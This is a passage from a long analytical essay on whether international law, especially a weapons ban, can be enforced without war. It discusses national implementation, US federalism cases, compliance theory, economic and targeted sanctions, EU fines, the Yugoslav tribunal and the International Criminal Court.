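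National judges must also be willing to cooperate. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to accept a Court of Justice ruling on bond purchases by the European Central Bank, and in 2021 Poland's constitutional tribunal rejected the primacy of parts of the EU treaties. If this can happen among close neighbours over money and judicial appointments, it is even more likely between rival powers over weapons.

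Europe went further for civil nuclear material. Under the Euratom Treaty of 1957, the European Commission inspects companies and can penalize them itself, with measures ranging from a warning to the removal of their nuclear material. In 1990 it placed the German fuel company ANF under outside administration for four months. But the treaty exempts material intended for defence, so these powers don't cover a government's weapons programme.

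### Why Congress may not command the states

In the United States, by contrast, Congress cannot order state governments to carry out federal law. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal law that made states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress instructed or take ownership of it. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), two sheriffs challenged a law that required local police chiefs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers, and the Court ruled five to four that Congress could not give such orders to state officers.

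The majority feared that the federal government could greatly increase its power by taking over the states' police at no cost to itself. Voters might also blame a sheriff for a policy Congress had chosen. Congress can still offer states money to help or send its own officers. State judges are in a different position, because the Constitution binds them to federal law. As Partan notes, the Supreme Court held in *Testa v. Katt* (1947) that Rhode Island's courts could not refuse to hear a federal claim.

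In his *Printz* dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer pointed out that Switzerland, Germany and the European Union leave much of the work of carrying out central laws to their member governments. They do so partly because they believe this interferes less with the members' independence and helps protect individual liberty. A central authority that works through local officials needs fewer officials of its own, and the local ones keep some say in how to apply the law. Justice Antonin Scalia answered for the majority that such comparisons might help people write a constitution but not interpret an existing one.

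Scalia's answer to Breyer does not apply here, because anyone who drafts a world security law is writing new rules. Breyer's argument is stronger for a world authority than for Congress, since people have more reason to fear a world police force than a few more federal agents. The majority's worry about blame also applies to treaties. A government that closes a popular laboratory can blame the treaty, and one that neglects the treaty can blame its parliament. But governments that are commanded to act may still default, and the slow spread of chemical weapons laws shows how long they can put off a duty they have accepted.

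### The laboratory under national implementation

National implementation works best when the forty people in the laboratory are working without their government's knowledge. Once the government finds out, it can deal with them itself, as long as it has a law that covers the weapon and officials able to enforce it. If the forty moved to a country without such a law, their home country could still try those who returned, provided its own law covered nationals abroad. By mid-2025, 132 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had told the OPCW that their laws fully covered nationals abroad.

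If a minister is sheltering the laboratory, the result depends on whether anyone else in the country can act. Independent prosecutors might bring charges, and a court with European-style powers could set aside a decree that protected the forty. Partan's proposal would let an international inspector start the case even if the attorney general refused. None of this would help in a country whose ruler controls the judges. The minister could also end a successful case with a pardon, as Musharraf did for Khan.

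If the government runs the laboratory as settled policy, national implementation hardly threatens the forty. Their government will not charge them, and they do not count as private actors under Resolution 1540 if national law authorises their work. The Harvard-Sussex draft would put them at risk when they travelled, but no such treaty is in force. Other countries can still hold the state responsible for breaking its promise, but they must then find a way, short of war, to make the government close the laboratory.

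## Whether a government can be made to obey without war

Hamilton thought that only an army could make a government obey a law. But Roger Fisher, the Harvard lawyer who later advised against punishing officials for breaching an arms limit, argued in his 1961 article "Bringing Law to Bear on Governments" that governments regularly obey courts that have no superior force behind them. When an American court awards damages against the United States, Congress normally pays, although nobody could seize the money if it refused. In 1952, after President Truman took over the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Truman commanded the army and the Court had no means of forcing him to comply, but he returned the mills the same day.

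Fisher explained the mechanism in a later lecture, *International Law* (1979). He thought criminal law does not work against governments, and that courts do better with something like an injunction. The court treats the violation as a dispute and orders the government to stop, but mostly does not act on what the government has already done, which makes the order fairly easy to obey. Officials have much to lose by defying it because they care about more than the case in front of them. Fisher compared them to poker players who want to win the hand, but also want to be well placed for the next one and don't want anyone to kick over the table. When he was a government lawyer and had won several cases in a row, a senior colleague told him that the government wanted to win each case but not all of them, since nobody would respect courts that always found for it.

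The states obey federal courts partly because the federal government is stronger than they are. Fisher remarked in the lecture that nobody had ever suggested bombing Mississippi for violating the Constitution. But in 1962, when the governor of Mississippi defied a court order to admit James Meredith, a Black student, to the state university, President Kennedy sent in federal marshals and then thousands of soldiers. Two people died in a riot over Meredith's admission. Fisher's better evidence is that the national government obeys its own courts, since no stronger government can force it to.

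*Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson, 2009) develops that comparison, arguing that constitutional law has the same weakness as international law because no force above the state can make it comply. Madison saw this too, and doubted that a bill of rights would restrain a determined majority. Goldsmith and Levinson think much of the apparent obedience exists because the Supreme Court has seldom opposed a united national majority and is cautious about foreign affairs. Some obedience is real, such as popular presidents leaving office after two terms, and they suggest that powerful people accept inconvenient rulings because they gain from having a working constitution.

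A government's obedience to its own courts can weaken. In *The Internationalization of American Domestic Law* (Dorf on Law, 2025), the legal scholar Michael Dorf writes that American administrations used to comply with almost all court orders but no longer appeared to in 2025. He adds that stronger states may put pressure on a state that breaks international law, but a citizen who sues the government has no outside power to turn to.

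International courts have a mixed record of getting governments to comply. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken the law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels there. The American government rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 1994 the Court awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, a border territory that Libya had occupied for two decades, and Libyan troops left within four months. Libya had already lost a war with Chad in 1987, so the ruling may have given it a respectable way out of the dispute.

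Fisher knew that governments are reluctant to accept a court's authority in advance. *Problems of International Adjudication and Compliance with International Law* discusses his proposal for a "post-decisional veto", under which the United States would accept the Court's jurisdiction but could suspend a judgment after hearing it. The article objects that he had not verified his belief that this would make governments more willing to go to court. With such a veto, a government that ran the hidden laboratory could lawfully keep it open, though it would have to reject the ruling in public.

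### Why states mostly keep their treaties

Louis Henkin, who had doubted that the United States would prosecute its own officials for breaking an arms ban, was more hopeful about international law in general. He wrote that nearly all nations observe "almost all of their obligations almost all of the time". In his view, officials weigh national interests within a legal system so familiar that they hardly notice it. Governments depend on its rules to trade, send ambassadors and keep their borders, and they usually follow them out of habit.

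Henkin's sentence is hard to test. Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had both served in the American government, argue in *On compliance* (1993) that no empirical procedure could establish the general level of compliance. They treat the claims that states usually comply and that states cheat whenever it benefits them as competing assumptions, and prefer the first. They think most breaches come from ambiguous treaty language, a lack of money or competent officials, or social and economic changes that the government could not control. Their remedy is therefore to clarify the rule, help the government carry it out, and make its conduct visible to others. They regard sanctions as costly and of doubtful legitimacy, because only major powers can impose them alone and they work best on weak countries.

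Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but argue that this is because most treaties require little. They imagine a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by three quarters and finds no increase in mistakes at concerts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra has switched to easier music. Governments also avoid signing treaties they expect to break. The useful measure is what Downs and colleagues call depth, which is how far a treaty makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway.

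Their model shows why deeper treaties need more enforcement. Two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty, and they agree to reduce them. If one cheats, it gains for one period, and the other then suspends the agreement for *n* periods. Let G be the gain from cheating, B the benefit that the cheat loses in each period of suspension, and δ the value of a benefit one period from now compared with the same benefit today. Cheating does not pay as long as

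G ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, so the cheat loses about 1.85 times B if the suspension lasts two periods and 19 times B if it is permanent. In their example, two periods are enough to deter cheating on a tariff cut of 5 percent. But G grows faster than B as the cuts get deeper, so even permanent suspension cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

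Retaliation is less effective at protecting a weapons ban than a trade agreement. A country that spends a year finishing a bomb is better able to resist retaliation the next year, whereas cheating on tariffs gives it no such advantage.

The history of arms control mostly fits the argument made by Downs and colleagues. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement froze the number of land-based missile launchers at a time when the United States was not building any. The second would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and several countries broke it. Two American aircraft carriers were nearly 36,000 tons each when the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth. The treaties that cut missiles and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War fit the argument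 less well, since they were deep but had no provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have disarmed anyway. They may be right, but depth is difficult to measure because it depends on a guess about what would have happened without the treaty.

### What economic sanctions have achieved

Economic sanctions are the main way to pressure a whole state without war. The League of Nations imposed them on Italy in 1935 but failed to stop the conquest of Ethiopia. The founders of the United Nations wanted something stronger, but as Sohn's introduction to *Enforcing International Law* (1983) recounts, the great powers could not agree on the composition of the planned UN force. Since then, apart from a few authorised wars, the Security Council has relied mostly on peacekeepers and sanctions.

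Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott compiled the best-known record of sanctions in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a partial concession was enough if sanctions contributed substantially to it. The 1990 edition lists 40 successes in 115 cases and the 2007 edition lists 70 in 204, about a third in each.

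In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes and accepted only five. He required that the target concede a significant part of the demand and that no other explanation for the concession be more credible. By his count, force had settled 18 of the cases, the target had made no real concession in eight, six were ordinary trade disputes, and three were too unclear to judge. That lowers the success rate to about 4 percent.

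Elliott replied that Pape was asking whether sanctions can replace force, while the dataset measured whether they had helped. Pape's question is closer to Hamilton's. If sanctions succeeded in 18 cases only because an army was also involved, those cases support Hamilton. Pape's figure is probably too pessimistic, though, because neither count includes many cases in which a government gave in to a threat. Governments that would give in tend to do so early, so the sanctions that countries impose fall disproportionately on stubborn targets. A later dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, has 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 and includes threats that nobody carried out.

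The success of sanctions also depends on their goal. In the 2007 edition of Hufbauer's study, sanctions succeeded in about half of cases when they sought a modest change of policy, such as the release of a prisoner. They succeeded in about three in ten cases when they sought to weaken a country's military, and in only four of 19 when they sought to stop a military adventure. Getting a government to obey a weapons ban is one of the harder goals.

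### Iraq in the 1990s

The Security Council imposed a nearly total trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The embargo did not get the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and an American-led coalition drove it out early in 1991. The Council then made lifting the embargo conditional on Iraq giving up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. It lifted the embargo only in May 2003, after the United States and its allies had invaded Iraq and overthrown the government.

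Under UN sanctions, Iraq's economy collapsed, public salaries lost nearly all their value, and most families came to depend on government food rations. *Reforming the United Nations* (2022), which advocates a world federation, argues that sanctions in general fall hardest on the poorest and often unite people behind the guilty leaders. Much of this criticism fits Iraq. The government rejected the first UN offer to let it sell oil for food, and a programme began only at the end of 1996. A UN inquiry under Paul Volcker later found that the regime had collected about $1.8 billion in kickbacks and surcharges from that programme. Rationing also gave the government more control over the people the embargo was hurting.

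The best-known estimate of the harm from sanctions on Iraq, that they killed half a million children, is almost certainly wrong. Campaigners drew it from a 1999 UNICEF survey, which found that deaths of children under five in most of the country had risen from 56 to 131 per thousand births. Surveys after 2003 found no such rise, and in 2017 Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in *BMJ Global Health* that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated the earlier data. Iraqis did go hungry and become poorer, but nobody has a reliable count of the deaths.

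The embargo and inspections helped to disarm Iraq. After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. But Iraq disarmed only after losing a war and under continued threat of bombing, so the case does not show that sanctions alone can disarm a country. Iraq had also concealed so much that the American and British governments did not believe it had disarmed, and they invaded.

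### Iran and North Korea

Iran is the best example of sanctions limiting a nuclear programme, and also of how such a success can be reversed. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, it gave up about 98 percent of its enriched uranium and cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 in return for sanctions relief. International inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for several bombs if enriched further.

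Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany restored the UN sanctions that the agreement had lifted. China and Russia did not accept this as valid, and in September 2026 they vetoed the American draft on monitoring. Iran therefore no longer counts as a case of obedience without war. The episode also shows a difficulty that Hamilton did not discuss. A government will give something up to end a penalty only if it believes the penalty will not return, and the country that imposes sanctions may be unable to promise that beyond its next election.

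Sanctions have been much less successful against North Korea, which still has nuclear weapons in 2026. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006, and the Security Council then began a series of increasingly severe sanctions. By the end of 2017 these banned most of its exports and capped its imports of refined oil. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests over that period, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had about 50 warheads in early 2025. China accounts for most of its trade and has not wanted it to collapse. The sanctions remain in force on paper, but in March 2024 Russia, which bought North Korean shells for its war in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them.

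North Korea's leaders also had reason to think disarming was dangerous. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 after years of sanctions, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its government.

### Fines on members of the European Union

If a member of the European Union does not comply with a judgment of the Court of Justice, the European Commission can take it back to the Court, which may order it to pay a lump sum, a daily penalty, or both. The Court first did this in 2000, when it fined Greece €20,000 a day for an illegal waste dump in Crete. Greece paid, and closed the dump the next year. Downs and colleagues note that member states strengthened the Court's power to punish them while deepening their cooperation in the 1990s, as their argument would predict.

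In June 2024 the EU's Court of Justice fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier ruling that its treatment of asylum seekers broke EU law. The Hungarian government refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Hungary. The deduction cost the Union almost nothing, which made the threat credible. The American Congress of the 1780s had no similar payments to withhold from the states. The Commission could collect the fine without Hungary's cooperation, but only Hungary could change its asylum rules, and a year after the judgment it still had not done so.

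### Stakes, courts and dependence

Whether a government obeys depends first on how much it would lose by obeying. Truman could govern without the steel mills, and Greece could find somewhere else for its rubbish, but North Korea's rulers think their survival depends on the bomb. Most governments would lose little by obeying a weapons ban, since many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as realists cited by Goldsmith and Levinson observe, have neither the wish nor the resources to build nuclear weapons. High overall compliance with such a treaty is therefore weak evidence of how the few governments that want nuclear weapons will behave, because they have far more to lose by obeying.

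A security law may also lack the advantage of independent courts. Fisher's mechanism depends on officials who would suffer politically for defying a judge, and neither North Korea nor Saddam Hussein's Iraq had judges who could rule against the leader. Even in a democracy, weapons programmes are secret and judges tend to defer to the executive on defence. Partan expected courts and other branches of government to stop upholding a disarmament agreement once it had lost public support, for example because people believed the other side was cheating. A security law would need the courts most at that point, but they are more useful earlier, while officials are still divided.

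The enforcing body also has more influence over a government that needs something from it. In the mid-1970s South Korea was buying a French plant that could extract plutonium for its secret nuclear weapons programme. The United States, which had troops in South Korea and was helping to finance its reactors, threatened to reconsider both, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. In 1988 American pressure also made Taiwan shut down a reactor that could have produced material for a bomb. Neither case required a war, although the stakes were high for both governments. Each depended on American protection, and losing it would have been more dangerous than not having the bomb.

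A world authority would start with much less to withhold. It could try to make its members dependent by controlling something they want, such as nuclear fuel or a shared technology, but a large country could often make its own or buy it from a friendly one. Security law therefore does badly on all three tests when a great power or a country it protects wants the weapon, and better when a small country depends on the states that enforce the ban.

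Governments sometimes give in to courts, threats and the loss of money, so Hamilton's choice between war and disobedience was too stark. If the hidden laboratory were in a country like South Korea in 1975, that country's main ally could probably get it closed with a private warning. In a country like North Korea, the forty people working there could go on through decades of sanctions.

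## Whether people can be punished when their government protects them

Binding individuals improves on sanctioning whole countries only if someone can arrest the individuals. Hamilton expected arrests to be routine, because a state could stop them only by obstructing them openly, which it would seldom dare to do. Four conflicts in the United States between 1791 and 1861 tested that expectation.

### American resistance to federal law

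In 1791 Congress taxed distilled spirits, as Treasury Secretary Hamilton had proposed. Many farmers in western Pennsylvania, who turned much of their grain into whiskey, refused to pay. In July 1794 a federal marshal delivered court summonses to distillers there, and within days several hundred armed men burned down the regional tax inspector's house. A Supreme Court justice certified that the courts and marshals could not enforce the law, and President Washington called out nearly 13,000 militiamen from four states. The rebels scattered before the army arrived. Juries convicted two men of treason, and Washington pardoned both.

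The Whiskey Rebellion limits Hamilton's argument, because it took an army to enforce a law on private citizens who had no state government supporting them. But much of it went as he had predicted. Pennsylvania's governor at first wanted the state's courts to handle the matter, then supplied his share of the troops. The army looked for particular suspects instead of treating Pennsylvania as an enemy, and very few people died. Many distillers in Kentucky evaded the same tax for years without a rebellion, and Congress repealed it in 1802. Hamilton had warned that legislatures could defeat a law by doing nothing, and ordinary people can do the same if their neighbours on the jury agree with them.

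The nullification crisis of 1832 supports him better. South Carolina's leaders hated the federal tariff, but federal officers collected it from merchants in Charleston, so the state could not stop it by doing nothing. A state convention had to declare the tariff void, forbid anyone to collect it, and require officials and jurors to swear to uphold this. No other state joined in. Congress authorised President Andrew Jackson to use troops, and to move the customs house to a fort or a ship in the harbour and hold cargoes there until the merchants paid in cash. South Carolina withdrew its ordinance in March 1833. But Congress had also agreed to lower the tariff over the next decade, so open resistance won the state much of what it wanted.

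Hamilton's distinction worked less well when the arrest depended on a state. In 1860 the governor of Ohio refused to hand over Willis Lago, a free Black man whom Kentucky had charged with helping an enslaved woman to escape. Ohio treated Kentucky's demand much as the states had treated Congress's requisitions for money. The Supreme Court held in *Kentucky v. Dennison* (1861) that the Constitution obliged the governor to surrender Lago, but that no federal court could make him do it. That remained the rule until 1987.

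By then South Carolina was leaving the union. The federal judge in Charleston had resigned the day after Abraham Lincoln's election in November 1860, and the federal attorney and marshal resigned too. Hamilton's plan relied on officers on the spot, but these were local people who sided with their state. President James Buchanan told Congress that without them he could not enforce the law through the courts there, and that replacements would be hard to find. When Lincoln called out 75,000 militiamen in April 1861, he used almost the same legal formula as Washington, that the resistance was too powerful for courts and marshals. Legally he was still enforcing the law against individuals, but in practice the union fought eleven state governments for four years, and about 700,000 soldiers died.

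### Germany after two world wars

The Allies tried to punish individual Germans after both world wars. After the first, the Treaty of Versailles provided for a trial of the Kaiser, but the Netherlands had given him refuge and refused to hand him over. In 1920 the Allies asked Germany to surrender nearly 900 other suspects. Germany had lost the war but still had its own government, which also refused. The Allies settled for trials in Germany's supreme court at Leipzig and submitted 45 cases. The court tried about a dozen men and convicted roughly half of them. Two submarine officers received the longest sentences, four years each, for firing on lifeboats, and both soon escaped.

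In 1945 no German government remained to protect the accused. The Allies occupied the whole country and held its leaders, prisons and archives. The main Nuremberg tribunal tried 22 men and convicted 19, and American judges then tried another 177 people in the same city and convicted 142.

The Nuremberg trials are not evidence that holding individuals liable avoids a war, because the Allies arrested the defendants after the most destructive war in history had removed the government that would have protected them.

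### How the Yugoslav tribunal accounted for everyone

The Security Council created the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in 1993, during the war in Bosnia. The tribunal had no police, and few defendants arrived in its first years. In 1995 it indicted Radovan Karadžić and Ratko Mladić, the political and military leaders of the Bosnian Serbs. NATO soon had about 60,000 troops in Bosnia, but its commanders feared reprisals, and the two men stayed free. British soldiers made NATO's first arrest in Bosnia in July 1997, and killed another suspect who shot at them.

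The tribunal indicted 161 people and eventually accounted for all of them. The tribunal and its successor court convicted 93 and acquitted 18. The judges sent 13 to national courts, the prosecutors withdrew the charges against 20, and 17 died before their cases ended. Serbia arrested the last fugitive, Goran Hadžić, in July 2011, eighteen years after the tribunal began.

NATO troops caught some of the suspects in Bosnia. For those in Croatia and Serbia, other countries had to put pressure on the governments:

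- In October 1997 ten Bosnian Croats surrendered after the United States had held up international loans to Croatia.
- The United States made aid to Serbia conditional on cooperation by 31 March 2001. Police arrested the former president, Slobodan Milošević, the next day. The government flew him to The Hague in June, the day before a donors' conference that pledged more than $1 billion.
- The European Union postponed membership talks with Croatia in March 2005 because General Ante Gotovina was still free. The talks began in October, and Spanish police caught him in December. He was convicted but won his appeal.
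- The EU suspended talks with Serbia in 2006 over Mladić. Serbia arrested Karadžić in 2008 and Mladić in 2011, and became an official candidate for membership in 2012.

The tribunal's law bound individuals, but the tribunal got custody of many of them by the method described in the previous section, in which outsiders withhold something valuable from a government that depends on them. This worked on small countries that wanted to join the EU, and after Milošević had lost power. Complying was also dangerous. In March 2003, gangsters and members of a special police unit murdered Zoran Djindjić, the Serbian prime minister who had sent Milošević to The Hague, partly to stop further transfers.

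### The International Criminal Court

The permanent International Criminal Court (ICC) opened in 2002 and tries genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It has no police force and relies on states to carry out its warrants, as Global Issues' *What is the International Criminal Court?* (2024) explains.

By June 2024, ICC judges had issued 49 public arrest warrants and states had carried out 21, according to the Court's *The Court Today* (2024). The University of Minnesota's *International Criminal Court* puts the total issued at over 60 by early 2026. The *International Criminal Court case tracker* listed 77 defendants on 12 November 2026. The Court had convicted 15 of them, ten for international crimes and five for interfering with witnesses in a single case. Another 29 were in custody, had answered a summons, or no longer faced charges. The remaining 33, about 43 percent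 of the ICC's known defendants, were at large, though some of them may be dead or in a national prison. None of the Yugoslav tribunal's defendants are still at large.

Most of the people the Court has tried were rebels, militia leaders or people who had lost power, and their governments either wanted them gone or would not do much to keep them. Rodrigo Duterte, president of the Philippines from 2016 to 2022, is one of those who had lost power. He withdrew his country from the Court, but the Court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed before the withdrawal. His successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., refused to cooperate until his alliance with the Duterte family broke down. Philippine police then arrested Duterte in March 2025 and put him on a plane to The Hague the same day.

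The charges against Duterte list 84 murders and two attempted murders in his campaign against drugs (Corder, *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court over drug crackdown*, 2026). Prosecutors call these a sample of a much higher toll. Duterte pleaded not guilty when the trial opened on 30 November 2026 (Xinhua, *Former Philippine President Duterte pleads not guilty at ICC trial*, 2026).

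A suspect's treatment abroad depends on which country he visits. In January 2025, Italian police arrested Osama Elmasry Njeem, who is accused of crimes in Tripoli's prisons. Italy released him within days and flew him to Libya on a government plane. Germany arrested Khaled El Hishri, a former senior official at one of those prisons, and surrendered him to the Court in December 2025. Both countries are members of the Court and have the same duty to cooperate with it.

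A prosecution can also fail when the defendant does come to court. Uhuru Kenyatta answered the Court's summons and appeared before it even as president of Kenya. The case against him collapsed in 2014 after witnesses withdrew and prosecutors complained that Kenya was withholding records. A government that runs a secret laboratory would control most of the documents and witnesses too.

Leaders who are in office when an international court charges them have mostly stayed free until they lost power:

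| Leader | Charged | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Slobodan Milošević, Yugoslavia | 1999 | Lost power in 2000. The next government gave him up, and he died during his trial. |
| Charles Taylor, Liberia | 2003 | Went into exile in Nigeria, which gave him up in 2006. He is serving 50 years. |
| Ramush Haradinaj, Kosovo | 2005 | Resigned and surrendered within days. Judges acquitted him. |
| Omar al-Bashir, Sudan | 2009 | The army overthrew him in 2019 but did not hand him over. |
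| Muammar Gaddafi, Libya | 2011 | Rebels overthrew and killed him the same year. |
| Hashim Thaçi, Kosovo | 2020 | Resigned and surrendered. |
| Vladimir Putin, Russia | 2023 | At large |
| Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel | 2024 | At large |
| Haibatullah Akhundzada, Afghanistan | 2025 | At large |

The two leaders who surrendered while still in power both governed Kosovo, which depended on NATO and the EU for its security and much of its money. Al-Bashir visited several ICC member states while he was president. In 2015 a South African court ordered the government to keep him in the country, but he flew out anyway.

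Warrants do restrict leaders' travel. Putin stayed away from a summit in Johannesburg in August 2023. But Mongolia, a member of the Court, welcomed him the following year. Judge Tomoko Akane, the Court's president, told the General Assembly in *Presentation of the Court's Annual Report to the United Nations* (Akane, 2026) that in March 2026 judges again found that a member state had failed to arrest him on its territory.

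### Sanctions on the Court

Powerful governments have also targeted the judges. Akane said that in December 2025 a Moscow court sentenced her and eight other ICC officials in their absence to between three and a half and fifteen years in prison. The United States has sanctioned nine of the Court's eighteen judges, including Akane, so she had to give her speech by video.

On 9 October 2026 the American government sanctioned the International Criminal Court itself, accusing it of claiming jurisdiction over Americans and Israelis when neither country has joined. A temporary licence lets the Court keep operating for 180 days, until early April 2027, to give its members time to meet American concerns (Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026)).

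The United States wants members of the International Criminal Court to exempt citizens of all non-member countries from its jurisdiction, wherever they commit their crimes, as Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court's jurisdiction* (2026) explains. The article strongly opposes the demand and cites Amnesty International's secretary general, who says that the United States wants immunity for heads of state and an end to the investigation in Palestine. Russia, Israel and Myanmar are not members, but the Court has jurisdiction over their leaders for crimes committed in Ukraine, Palestine and Bangladesh, which are members.

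The United States objects that nobody should answer to a court that their country never accepted. The usual reply is that a foreigner who commits a crime in Ukraine is already subject to Ukrainian law, and that Ukraine may pass the case to judges it trusts. This argument is convincing for ordinary soldiers, but less so for a serving head of government, whom international law normally shields from other countries' courts. It also does not apply to a hidden laboratory if the forty people work entirely inside a country that has not joined, because they commit no crime on any member's territory.

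The Court was still operating in early December 2026. In October 2025 it had convicted a Sudanese militia commander, its first conviction in a case referred by the Security Council, and in September 2026 it had convicted a militia leader from the Central African Republic. But 32 public warrants were outstanding at the end of its reporting year, and six of its 125 members had given notice of withdrawal during that year. The sanctions and American visa restrictions forced its members to move their annual assembly from New York to The Hague, according to the ICC's *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2026). Justice in Conflict noted that no member had publicly ruled out changing the Court's founding treaty to satisfy the United States.

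### The crime of aggression

Aggression is the ICC crime closest to a world security law, and governments gave the Court the least power over it. Only someone able to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit the crime, and the attack must be a manifest violation of the UN Charter. The Court normally cannot try citizens of a non-member for aggression, even for invading a member. When the members brought the crime into force in 2018, they also excluded citizens of members that had not ratified the provisions on aggression.

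The Security Council can lift these limits by referring a case, but any permanent member can veto the referral. That is why the warrant for Putin accuses him of deporting Ukrainian children but not of starting the war. In July 2025, the Court's member states considered a proposal to give it the same jurisdiction over aggression as over the other crimes it tries, and they postponed the decision until 2029.

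Ukraine and its allies are building a separate court instead. Thirty-six states and the European Union created the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression in May 2026, according to Anderson's *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its "skeleton phase"* (2026). On 25 November Ukraine's parliament approved the agreement on running the tribunal, making Ukraine the tenth state to do so. At least sixteen must approve it before the tribunal can start work (h.ua's *Рада ратифікувала приєднання України до угоди про Керівний комітет Спеціального трибуналу* (2026)).

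The tribunal for Russia's invasion of Ukraine will be able to try generals and officials in their absence. Although the countries most determined to punish the invasion created it, its statute does not let it try a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister. A case against Putin, who ordered the invasion, would therefore have to wait until he leaves office.

### Whether the threat of trial deters

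A court that catches few people might still be useful if it deterred many others. The best-known test of this is Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons's 2016 paper, *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* They used yearly counts of civilians whom governments and rebel groups deliberately killed in countries with a recent history of civil war. They compared the killing before and after a country joined the Court, and as the Court became more active, allowing for differences such as type of government and intensity of fighting.

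Governments killed fewer civilians after joining the Court and when it was prosecuting more people. Rebel groups in general did not change much, but those that wanted recognition, for instance because they hoped to found a state, showed more restraint. Jo and Simmons distinguish fear of prison from fear of losing the support of voters, donors and foreign governments, and they think both matter.

The study's main weakness is that governments choose whether to ratify the treaty. A government already planning to behave better may be more likely to ratify, and statistical controls cannot fully rule this out. The counts also depend heavily on press reports.

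Fear of trial can also make a leader hold on to power. Alyssa Prorok found that civil wars were less likely to end while the ICC was pursuing a case in the country, unless the leaders also faced a serious risk of punishment at home. Daniel Krcmaric found that leaders responsible for atrocities became much less willing to go into exile after 1998, when Britain arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. Officials who had built a forbidden weapon would have a similar reason to keep it if giving it up meant losing power and being prosecuted.

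None of these studies is about weapons. Killing civilians often gains a government little and is hard to hide for long, so a modest risk of trial may be enough to deter it. A secret bomb programme has a much larger expected gain and a smaller chance of exposure. The research makes it plausible that personal liability would discourage some scientists and middlemen, especially those who want to travel or work abroad, but it gives little reason to expect that liability would discourage a leader who thinks the weapon will keep him in power.

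### Sanctions on named people

An arrest requires someone to get hold of the suspect, but a bank can freeze his account from another continent. The Security Council has relied on such measures since the embargo on Iraq discredited general sanctions. It puts people and companies on a list, and every state must then freeze their assets and refuse them entry.

The most thorough assessment, by a group of scholars called the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, covered 63 episodes of UN sanctions from the early 1990s onward. The group judged sanctions effective at changing the target's behaviour in 10 percent of episodes, at limiting what it could do in 28 percent, and at signalling that it had broken a norm in 27 percent. The episodes include arms embargoes and bans on goods such as diamonds, usually alongside negotiation or peacekeeping, so the figures do not isolate the effect of listing individuals.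 Still, they suggest that targeted sanctions are better at making a forbidden activity harder than at persuading people to stop it. That is useful for a weapons ban, because suppliers who cannot make payments or travel are less able to help a laboratory.

Listing people also lets the Council ruin someone without a trial, a problem that sanctions on states do not raise. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, went on the list in October 2001 as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda. The European Union froze his assets, and nobody showed him the evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him, because he had been unable to answer the accusations or have a court review them. It held that even a measure required by the Security Council had to respect fundamental rights under EU law.

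The Commission sent Kadi a short summary of reasons and kept him on the EU's list. He sued again, and in 2013 the Court of Justice ruled for him again. The court required at least one sufficiently detailed reason supported by evidence, and found none. The UN had removed him from its own list in October 2012.

Under pressure from these cases, the Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal from people on the al-Qaeda list. Since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove someone takes effect unless the sanctions committee unanimously rejects it or a member refers the case to the full Council. People on most other UN lists have no comparable review. The first ombudsperson, the Canadian lawyer Kimberly Prost, later became an ICC judge, and the United States placed her under sanctions in 2025.

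The Kadi judgments mean that a world authority cannot freely replace trials with lists, even though lists are easier to enforce. European courts would expect evidence, and evidence about a secret laboratory would often come from spies who do not want to reveal it. The judgments also show that a national or regional court can protect someone from the world authority's errors, which is a reason to keep such courts involved, but a government could use its own courts in the same way to protect the guilty.

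### When an arrest still requires pressure on a government

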